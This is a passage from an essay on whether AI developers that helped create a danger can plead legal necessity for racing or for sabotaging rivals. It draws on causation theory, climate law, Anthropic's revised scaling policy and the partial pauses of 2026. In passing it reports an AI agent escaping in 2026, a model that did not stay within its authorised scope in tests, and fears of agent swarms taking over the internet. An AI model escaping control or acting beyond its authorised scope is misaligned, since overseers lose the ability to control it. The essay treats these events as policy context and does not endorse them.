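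If any one of the four labs had not raced, the other three would still have brought about the system in 2030. Under the "but for" test, then, none of Labs A, B, C and D caused the emergency, even though there would have been no emergency if all four had held back.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a better test in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the result. The race between Labs A and B was enough to bring the date forward to 2030, and B on its own was not, so A is a cause. Other pairs give the same result for C and D.

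The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts uses a very similar case. Three people, acting separately, carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it goes over. Any two of them pushed hard enough to send it over, but none could have done it alone. The Restatement treats each person as a cause of the car's destruction.

The test counts even very small contributors as causes, which can be a problem. Suppose a danger arises once investors have put $100 billion into AI, and they have put in $150 billion. Someone who invested $1,000 is a cause, because his investment belongs to a set that adds up to exactly $100 billion and would fall short without it. A court therefore also needs a minimum size for contributions. The Restatement lets off a defendant who made only a trivial contribution to such a set, and the Commission's word "substantial" has a similar effect.

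But a replaceable contribution can still be large. Each of the four labs supplied half of what the danger required, which is a large contribution even though the other labs supplied more than enough to replace it. The investor's $1,000 would be a tiny contribution even if nobody else had been willing to make it. Premise 3 wrongly treats a contribution as small because others duplicated it.

A developer could argue that a contribution is substantial only if it makes a substantial difference. The Commission did not define "substantial", so this reading is possible. But it would let all four labs plead necessity simply because there were so many of them. If only two labs had been racing, each one's contribution would have been decisive, and both would lose the plea.

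The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses the same puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He defines the people who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

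In the example, two racing labs are enough to cause the emergency, so any three labs could have prevented it by staying out. Parfit's definition therefore does not pick out a single group, but every lab belongs to at least one such group of three. A video game company belongs to none, because its staying out would not have helped prevent the emergency.

He also describes a case that resembles premise 2. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. A lab that brought a dangerous system forward by one day could argue, like one of these torturers, that its own contribution made no noticeable difference, and the argument would be no more convincing.

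Parfit's argument shows that racing can be wrong even for a lab whose racing makes no difference to the outcome. It does not follow that the lab should later lose the plea of necessity, since on the two-act analysis it would answer for the racing separately.

### Deciding before the others have decided

Whether Lab A was at fault depends on what it knew when it decided, and at that point it could only guess what the other labs would do. The claim that someone else would have done it is easiest to make afterwards, when everyone can see that four labs raced.

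Suppose A thinks each of the other three labs will race with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A's choice matters only if exactly one of them races, and the chance of that is 3*p*(1 − *p*)².

| Chance that each other lab races | Chance of the emergency if A stays out | Chance of the emergency if A races | What A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 points |
| 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% | 9.6 points |
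| 99% | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 0.03 points |

At 80 per cent, Lab A expects its competitors to race and will probably turn out to be replaceable. Yet by racing it adds almost ten percentage points to the chance of an emergency that could kill everyone, and that increase would be hard to call incidental. At 99 per cent, it adds about three in 10,000, which is below even Saunders's one in 1,000.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that we should think about most supposedly harmless contributions in this way, because people can rarely be sure that their own act won't tip the balance, and the risk that it will is enough to make the act wrong. The last row of the table is awkward for this view because, when a disaster is almost certain whatever one does, that risk gives very little reason not to join in. We then need something like Parfit's argument to explain why joining in is wrong.

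The table also assumes that A's choice does not affect the other labs, which is unlikely in a race. Suppose that if A stayed out, each of the others would race with a probability of 50 per cent instead of 80. The chance of an emergency would then be 50 per cent if A stayed out and 99.2 per cent if it raced. A would almost double the danger by racing, but if all four labs raced, it would afterwards look just as replaceable as before.

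### The price of being replaceable

A developer that shows someone else would have created the same danger weakens its own case for working at the frontier. Anthropic says it needs to be there for the sake of safety. But if another company would have built the same models at the same time, that raises the question of what Anthropic's presence has achieved.

Anthropic could answer that someone else would have trained the models but would not have done the same safety research. This is consistent, and it may be true. But whatever makes building replaceable tends to make safety research replaceable too. If the investors' money would have gone to another lab, many of the safety researchers would have gone there as well and done some of the same work. Training on human feedback, for example, began before Anthropic existed, and some of the company's founders had worked on it at OpenAI.

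A developer that discounts its harm because other companies would have caused it anyway should discount its safety research in the same way. Suppose its models add 10 units of danger and its research removes 6. If, as it argues, 90 per cent of the danger would have come from other companies anyway, it added only 1 unit. But if 90 per cent of the research would also have happened anyway, it removed only 0.6 units and still made the world more dangerous. To show that it reduced the danger overall, it has to show that less than about 83 per cent of its research would have happened without it. That could be true, but the developer does not show it by discounting the harm and counting all of the research.

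If the developer instead drops the replaceability argument and says that its presence matters a great deal, it has to accept that the models it built probably mattered too.

Lab A's plea has a similar tension. The lab says that nobody else can stop Lab B in time. But if another company would otherwise have been in A's position at the frontier, that company could have stopped B too, so A cannot defend its years of racing by saying that they gave the world a rescuer. This is not a reason for A to stand aside now, because the other company does not exist and cannot help the people in danger.

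### Many emitters, one atmosphere

Governments make much the same excuse about climate change. In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gases and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 in an advisory opinion that is not binding but that lawyers are likely to treat as authoritative.

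The Court said that a state that has broken its obligations cannot avoid paying merely because other causes contributed to the damage, but that the injured state must still show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. It rejected some participants' argument that nobody could establish causation for something as diffuse as climate change, and others' argument that the Court should presume it. The Court conceded that the link is "more tenuous" than it is for local pollution and said that judges would have to establish it case by case.

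The fact that many other states also emitted does not protect a state either. The Court said that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, and that an injured state may hold one emitting state responsible without pursuing the rest. It quoted its 2022 judgment in Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda, where it had said that courts should sometimes divide responsibility for an injury among the actors who caused it.

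Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, cites another passage, under which even an activity that is "insignificant in isolation" can trigger the duty to prevent harm, because the risk comes from the sum of all emissions. This is close to Parfit's view.

The Court was discussing breaches of the law and the reparation due for them, not necessity, and under Article 25 a state can contribute to an emergency without breaking any law. Still, the opinion weakens a developer's argument that its share does not count because so many others contributed. It is more favourable to a developer that admits to a small share, because a minor contributor could pay a minor part if judges can divide responsibility.

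In practice, the payments might be modest. Foster notes that the Congo asked for some 13 billion dollars and the Court awarded 325 million, about 2.5 per cent. The Court can exceptionally award such a "global sum" when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. Foster suggests that a cautious reader should expect no more than this from a climate case, and perhaps only a declaration that the state broke the law.

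Dividing responsibility for AI would be harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so each country's share can be calculated by adding up its emissions. No such unit exists for how much a lab has hastened a dangerous AI system. A court could consider the computing power each lab had used, the methods it had published or how much its launches had sped up its rivals, and each of the four labs would argue for whichever measure gave it the smallest share.

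### When everyone who could act has contributed

Suppose that only a frontier lab could recognise Lab B's run as dangerous and disable it in time. Labs A, C and D could all do this, but all three have contributed to the danger by racing. A strict contribution bar would deny the necessity plea to all three and leave it open to people who could not stop the run, because the ability to stop it comes from the same years of work that count as the contribution.

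Governments may not be in a better position. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state may be responsible for its own failure to exercise due diligence in regulating private emitters. That strengthens the case for counting a government's failure to regulate its AI labs as a contribution to the danger. The bar on invoking necessity would then exclude the governments best placed to step in, much as Diamond feared it would in a pandemic.

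Lawyers have met the problem in debates about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Reichwein, Hubert and colleagues (2015), in *State responsibility for environmental harm from climate engineering*, consider a state that releases reflective particles into the stratosphere. This could reduce the damage from global warming, but it might also make water scarcer in some regions or harm the ozone layer, and so break the state's duty to prevent environmental harm abroad. They think necessity is probably the most relevant defence. But they conclude that the state might not be able to use it, because the entire community of states has at least partly caused global warming, and they cite the Danube case in support.

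Taken literally, this reasoning would bar both the United States and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with tiny emissions, from pleading necessity. Under the Commission's threshold, Tuvalu would not be barred, because its contribution is about as peripheral as a contribution can be. The largest emitters would still be barred, but others could act without them. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, say that many states, and even some non-state actors, could afford the technique. AI differs in an important way, because a lab that has done little to advance AI is unlikely to be able to stop Lab B, while a country that emits very little can still be able to cool the planet.

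The contribution bar might never decide a geoengineering case, because the plea could fail on other grounds. Corbett (2022), in *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering*, calls necessity a "poor fit" for a state that acts alone. The future harms are uncertain, which makes it hard to show that they are imminent, and the particles would affect the entire planet indefinitely. He allows that a severe heatwave might justify a brief, local use. His main objection is that necessity developed in fairly self-contained disputes between a few states. The contribution bar seems to have developed in the same way. Asking whether a state had helped cause the danger made sense when two countries were building dams on one river, but it is much less useful when every state has contributed.

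Refusing the plea could also do harm. A state that acts wrongfully has to stop, and Reichwein and colleagues point out that suddenly ending a large geoengineering project would make the planet warm rapidly. Stopping could therefore cause the kind of environmental damage the law was meant to prevent. A court that refused Lab A's plea while the danger lasted would have a similar problem, since the usual remedy would be to make A switch Lab B's systems back on.

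Geoengineering may hurt countries that have emitted very little, so it resembles knocking down a bystander's barn. Martin (2020), in *Atmospheric Intervention?*, describes a case closer to Lab B's, in which the target is itself a source of the danger. In his scenario, set in 2030, Brazil is building coal-fired power plants and letting the Amazon be cleared, and a coalition led by the United States attacks a power complex with cruise missiles. The Security Council has been unable to go beyond sanctions because several of its permanent members are breaking their own climate obligations. Governments also welcome having someone to blame when they want to distract people from their own failures.

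Martin says that necessity cannot justify the use of force, and he is warning about such an attack, not recommending it. But his scenario helps explain the appeal of a contribution bar. When many parties have caused a danger together, each has an interest in blaming it on another. Lab A might honestly believe that Lab B's run is the whole problem, and A would benefit if everyone else believed it too.

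A supporter of the bar could keep it strict and accept that nobody may stop the run. That might be reasonable if they thought most such emergencies would be false alarms, but we are assuming that this one is real. A threshold would not help either, because the four labs contributed equally and it would bar all of them or none.

The milder rule suggested for the builder, who would have to stand back if a neighbour could do the job, could be extended to compare contributors. Someone who had helped to cause the emergency could still plead necessity unless a person who had contributed clearly less was able and willing to act in time. If C had joined the race late and contributed little, A would have to let C stop the run, and both would have to give way to a competent body that had played no part. This rule would keep the bar's attractive preference for a rescuer who is less responsible for the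 emergency, while still allowing someone to stop the run.

Each lab would tend to rank its own contribution low, so a court would have to check the ranking afterwards, and contributions to AI dangers are hard to measure. The lab that contributed least may also be the least competent, so "able" would have to mean able to do the job without making things worse. If A, C and D had contributed equally, the rule would not choose between them. Any of them could act, so each might wait for one of the others to do it.

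## Stopping one's own part first

The builder's part in the fire ended when the grass caught light, so a court can only decide how much to hold it against him. A frontier developer is usually still training its own models when it objects to a rival's, so it is still adding to the danger and can stop. Someone who has never built an AI model has no such option. A developer may therefore fail the "only way" condition where a stranger would pass it, even in a legal system that does not bar the defence to those who contributed to the danger.

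### The open valve

Suppose diesel is leaking into the burning grass from a tank on the builder's trailer, through a valve he can reach. If the fire would die out once he closed the valve, he cannot plead necessity for knocking down the barn. He would lose even in Germany, where section 34 does not address who caused the danger, because he had an easy, lawful way to save the village.

If the fire already has enough dry grass to reach the village, closing the valve will not stop it, so he should also knock down the barn. He should still close the valve, because the gap left by the barn may not stop a fire he keeps feeding.

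Lab A could be in either situation. Suppose Labs A and B are each about to start a dangerous training run, the two runs would go wrong independently, and no other lab is close to starting one. The table gives the chance that at least one run kills everyone.

| Risk from each run | Neither stops | A halts its own run | A disables B's run | A does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 10%, B's 10% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
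| A's 8%, B's 10% | 17.2% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| A's 2%, B's 10% | 11.8% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

In the first row, A can protect people just as well by halting its own run as by breaking into B's systems, so its plea fails. In the second, a court would have to decide whether two percentage points justify the break-in. The committee in the Enron case raised a similar question, about lawful measures that are less effective, and left it open. In the third row, halting achieves too little to count as an alternative, and most labs would presumably place themselves there and their rivals in the first row.

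Even there, A has no good reason to continue its own run after disabling B's. A could lawfully remove the remaining 2 per cent risk, and it can no longer say that B would get there first. If A carries on, people will suspect that it mainly wanted a competitor out of the way. But A would still have been right to disable B's run, just as the builder should save the village even if he selfishly keeps his digger. A court could punish A's own run separately.

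### "If we stop, they won't"

AI companies don't usually talk about sabotaging one another. They appeal to necessity more often to explain why they keep building:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous, and other companies will build it whatever we do.
2. If we stopped, less careful companies would take the lead.
3. That would be worse than our carrying on.
4. So we have to carry on.

This argument has the form of a necessity plea, since the company admits that it is adding to a danger and claims that this is the only way to avert a worse one. Racing is generally lawful, so a court may never have to consider the argument. But the companies make it to their employees, regulators and the public, who can still ask whether it meets the usual conditions for necessity.

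Premise 1 treats the other companies' conduct as something a company cannot influence, like the weather. The captain of the *Reynolds* had no influence over the storm that kept him at the dock, but AI companies watch and respond to one another. If Lab A races because B is racing, and B races because A is, each can be sincere and right about what the other will do, even though the two of them may be the only cause of the race.

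Bloggers debated the argument publicly in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who defends two-act analysis) attacked a view he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that companies worried about AI are obliged to stop whatever their competitors do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises his case before rejecting it. Scott Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, careful companies were ahead when it mattered. He thinks those companies would lose that chance by stopping now.

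Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this fallback plan amounts to openly trying to dominate the field. Under both plans, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to reach dangerous AI before the bad guys do. That seems a little too strong, because a company bent on domination would not use its lead for safety. But competitors can see only that a company is speeding up, not what it intends to do with its lead, and they respond to the speed. Until the company uses its lead for safety, the two plans therefore have much the same effect on the race.

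### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company once committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

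Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

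People on LessWrong argued about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noted that an earlier text about such commitments did not explicitly include that promise, but thought it would be odd to infer an exception for when other developers carry on. Anthropic's new policy largely settles the question by describing the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

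Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs.

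Anthropic's new policy reverses the burden of proof. A state that pleads necessity has to show that it had no other way to avert the danger, but under the policy Anthropic carries on unless there is evidence that its lead is large enough for it to stop. That evidence will seldom exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

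The timing also makes necessity harder to plead. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Under Article 25, a state cannot rely on a danger that it merely fears may exist. Anthropic could answer that it is more honest to withdraw a promise early than to break it in a crisis. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a broader defence from Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place. Still, a company that expects to need an exception can write it into the rule instead of dropping the rule.

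Other companies have moved in the same direction. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its latest safety grades for AI companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

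### Closing the other way out

Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the institute, thinks the companies have no right to complain about the race. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He added that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* also traces his argument to the industry's choice to resist binding rules.

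Nobody can check what would have happened if the companies had lobbied for strict laws. Governments had their own reasons for not passing any, and an American law would not have bound Chinese companies. But the criticism also applies to any lobbying that continues today. Suppose the builder had campaigned for years to close the local fire station. If it had closed before the fire, he could truthfully say that no engine would arrive in time, though he might answer for the campaign separately. If it were still open and he were phoning the crew to tell them not to come, he could hardly plead that he had no alternative. Likewise, a developer that still pays lobbyists to block binding limits cannot credibly say that racing is its only remaining option.

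That describes some companies better than others. Amodei now wants Congress to pass several such limits. Yet in October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting became public, and according to UA.News, one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

### The partial stops of 2026

The companies slowed down in 2026, sometimes without waiting for one another. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned run. After an agent escaped in September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved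 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

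He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

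On 30 November Anthropic went further, announcing that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with over 100 more employees to follow.

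Critics were unimpressed, including the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a year that included a complete six-week stop would bring about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate.

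Outsiders also have difficulty checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, although the company's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

These stops are small, but they matter to the plea because a company that has paused for two weeks or six can't say that competition makes pausing impossible. The Press Trust of India's report and the shelved model suggest that a company can be frightened enough to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing. Nobody has tried a long, complete halt, so the companies could still be right that they would lose their position if they did.

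### What the reply would have to show

Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, gives the standard reply to anyone who wants a company to stop alone. A leading company can afford costly precautions because it has a lead. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

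The reply first needs evidence that the companies next in line are less careful. In the July grades, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic therefore has some support for saying that it would be bad if xAI took the lead. It has much less reason to say so about OpenAI or Google, which are the more obvious candidates to take its place. OpenAI might deserve a lower grade after the summer's break-ins, but Anthropic had break-ins too.

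The company also has to show that its lead improves safety more than its racing reduces it. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose a company's racing brings a dangerous system six months closer and gives the company a three-month lead, which it uses entirely to study the system before anyone else has one. Those three months of study have to improve safety more than the six months of ordinary research that everyone would otherwise have had time for.

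Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Time spent with a powerful system may be worth several times as much as time spent with those models. But this argument also counts against racing now, because he thinks today's models are good enough to learn from and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. It supports a necessity plea only if the company will use its lead to slow down when the time comes. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei says it has given up parts of its lead before.

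Finally, the reply assumes that rivals would ignore a company that stopped. This is harder to believe given Anthropic's own theory of how it does good, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it, partly to keep attracting talented staff. Eleven companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy, and OpenAI promised to follow its example on evaluators. Perhaps some competitors would also follow if it paused. Anthropic can fairly answer that a company gives up far more by pausing than by admitting evaluators, but it cannot know how rivals would respond to a long pause until somebody tries one.

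Rivals may also not be the real reason for carrying on. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, as well as the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, Anthropic is racing because it thinks racing is a good idea, not because it is forced to, and it would have to defend that on grounds other than necessity.

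Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise is admirable, but it fits badly with the February policy. If stopping alone only gives careless developers the lead, it would still do so after Anthropic lost faith in its own methods. Häggström thinks the company should stop regardless, because he holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay its destruction. His principle is convincing when stopping does delay the disaster. But if stopping would bring the disaster closer, the same concern for the world would favour continuing, so he still needs an answer to those who think a lone pause would have that effect.

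### Publishing the evidence, or stopping first

Lab A might hope to satisfy its critics by publishing what it knows instead of halting. Anthropic's policy contains a version of this. If Anthropic judges that AI risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' systems pose risks anyway, it must publish a fuller report than usual. The report must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

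This is an improvement on an executive telling a journalist that rivals are blazing ahead, because outsiders can check the premises. But Anthropic still decides whether the risk is high, and it has to obtain an outside review only in certain cases. Disclosure also does not reduce the company's own contribution to the danger. In the diesel example, the builder would be announcing how much is leaking and why he thinks closing the valve would not help. People will have more reason to believe him when he turns to the barn if he is right, but if he is wrong, diesel that he could have stopped is still leaking.

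Publishing evidence about Lab B is more useful, because B's staff, investors and government could act on it. Lab A should normally publish before it breaks in, unless the evidence would show other labs how to build the same thing.

A conditional halt comes closer to what critics are asking for, but much depends on who has to act first. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same as one "that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. Such an offer is easy to make and leaves the company's contribution to the danger unchanged.

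Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company should pause first and resume if the others do not follow. Its researchers would work on alignment and products during the pause, so it would not have to dismiss them. He also doubts that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than to simply pause, because a conditional pause would require them to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams.

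A developer can also stop its own work without an agreement with its competitors. That helps because competition law may treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exemptions from those rules for safety work.

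The weak point of a pause is verification, because rivals will not follow a pause they cannot see. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given evaluators everything an employee would get. If evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped its large training runs, a pause of a few weeks would be a reasonable test of whether rivals would follow. The company would risk part of a lead of a few months, but if rivals did not follow, it could say from experience that stopping had failed.

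Lab A has not tried stopping its own training. In the hypothetical, B refused to stop, but if A was still racing when it asked, B may have refused only to stop alone, which A had also refused to do. A should therefore halt its own runs and ask again. If B's run is hours away and there is no time for a reply, A can still switch off its own training before interfering with B's.

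## Decisive action against a rival: three cases

Suppose Lab A has halted its own training and again asked Lab B to stop, and Lab B has refused. Lab A could break into Lab B's systems, Lab A's government could sabotage the training run, or Lab A could give its evidence to someone who had no part in the race and let them decide. Lab A's own part in causing the danger counts very differently in each case.

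No court has ruled on anything like these cases, and nobody seems to have applied the law on self-created emergencies to AI developers in print. Writers on national security have discussed sabotaging foreign AI projects, and AI researchers have argued about who should be allowed to stop one. The conclusions here are inferred from the general rules, and a court might reach different ones.

### Lab A disables the run itself

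Lab A's engineers break into B's computers, corrupt the files the run depends on and lock B's staff out. Lab A could be any of three kinds of company. A careful lab studied safety on models well behind the frontier, though B later used some of its published methods. A knowing racer told its own staff that the race was dangerous but took part anyway. A planner raced to get far enough ahead to shut the other labs down and be the only one left.

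The table gives the likely fate of each lab's necessity defence, assuming that it meets every other condition.

| Rule | Careful lab | Knowing racer | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict contribution bar | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| New York | Probably kept | Probably lost | Lost |
| Model Penal Code | Kept | Kept for the break-in, lost for the damage | Same as the racer |
| Canada, *Perka* | Kept | Depends on whether it should have foreseen having to break the law | Probably lost |
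| Germany, section 34 | Kept | Kept | Probably kept, though fault may count in the weighing |
| Two-act analysis | Kept, with nothing else to answer for | Kept, but it answers for the racing if any law covers it | Kept, but it may answer for the loss of B's project |

The careful lab does well everywhere except under a strict bar, which is a good reason to dislike strict bars.

Under the Model Penal Code, the racer keeps its defence to the break-in but loses it for the damage. Laws against breaking into computers usually require the intruder to know that he has no permission, and past recklessness does not amount to that knowledge. But a person can commit criminal mischief recklessly. The result is peculiar because a jury would have to find that the engineers were justified in getting into B's computers to stop the run, but not in stopping it.

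The planner looks like Robinson's grand schemer but may not be one, because the schemer wanted the fire. A planner that expects somebody to build a deadly system whatever it does, and wants to be able to prevent that, is closer to a man who does nothing wrong by keeping a digger ready because his neighbours are careless with matches.

A lab can't prepare to be the last one left without building at the frontier, which adds to the danger. The plan itself adds more. Some AI researchers argued in 2022 that a company which intends to shut its rivals down by force will frighten them as soon as they learn of it, which is likely to happen when its staff change jobs. Fearing attacks on their property, and perhaps on their employees, the rivals hurry and take more risks. If this argument is right, the company was helping to create the emergency before it acted against anyone. That makes it at least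 reckless if it understood the effect on its rivals, even if it never wanted an emergency.

#### What B's own past changes

If B raced just as recklessly as A, people at Lab A will feel that B has no right to complain, and they are partly right. B would look hypocritical if it condemned A for racing, and a civil court might reduce any compensation to reflect B's share of the blame. If B's project was worth $2 billion and the two labs were equally at fault, A might owe $1 billion. B's fault also makes its loss easier to justify than the loss of a bystander's barn.

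None of this restores a necessity defence that A has lost. The prosecutor brings the charge for the public, so B's hypocrisy is not an answer to it. The plea also never depended on B's guilt. Surocco had done nothing wrong, and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article on necessity in cyber operations, makes the same point about states. If a New York court refuses A's plea, the reason will be A's own fault, however B has behaved.

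If the barn belonged to the second careless builder, whose van started the other fire, he could hardly complain about losing it. But the first builder still parked in the long grass, and a court that denies him the necessity defence for parking there has no reason to allow it because of who owned the barn.

B's fault could also let A plead defence of others, the defence available to someone who stops an attacker. On Ferzan's account of provocateurs, A's past conduct should not bar A from using it. But the law on defending others usually requires an unlawful attack or something close to one, and training an AI model is generally legal. If legislators made training runs like B's a crime, A would have a much better argument.

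Now suppose that B was careful and A was wrong to think B's run dangerous, though A could not have been sure whether the danger was real when it acted. B's complaint is then at its strongest, because it has lost a safe project to a competitor's mistake. Many legal systems will still protect A if its mistake was reasonable. A's past conduct matters more here than anywhere else in the case, since the race may have caused the mistake. Racing companies keep secrets, so A may have feared B's run only because it couldn't see B's precautions, and B may have hidden them from a rival it had good reason to distrust. A court could fairly say that A helped create the conditions that made its mistake likely.

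#### Five labs with their fingers on the button

I think all three labs would be right to stop a run that really would kill everyone, and that the racer and the planner should answer for what they did before. The best objection is that the rule must also work for labs that are mistaken. Suppose five labs watch one another, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a rival's harmless run is deadly. The chance that at least one of them attacks is then about 41 per cent. Letting racers plead necessity would also let the people with the strongest commercial reasons for suspicion act on it.

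This objection is serious, but it applies to private action in general. The figure would be the same 41 per cent for five labs with spotless records. If racers are more prone to error, say 20 per cent each, the figure rises to 67 per cent, and a judge should examine their evidence more closely. The contribution bar is a poor remedy because it would also exclude a racer with overwhelming evidence. The objection does show why it would be better for somebody other than a lab to decide.

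### A government sabotages a foreign project

A government is the obvious candidate to take decisive action against a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to build up their own AI. Schmidt used to run Google, so the strategy comes partly from someone who helped build the industry.

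Suppose a government takes both pieces of advice. It pays for data centres, buys from its own labs and leaves them mostly unregulated. When a foreign project gets close to superintelligence, the government's cyber command wrecks the training run.

#### Whether it needs to plead necessity

Sabotaging a rival's AI may not break any rule of international law. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two law professors, considered American sabotage of Chinese AI in an article for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They concluded that an operation such as secretly corrupting training data would probably not count as a use of force, and that no rule of international law forbids cyber sabotage as such. If they are right, a careful enough operation needs no defence, so it doesn't matter who helped cause the emergency.

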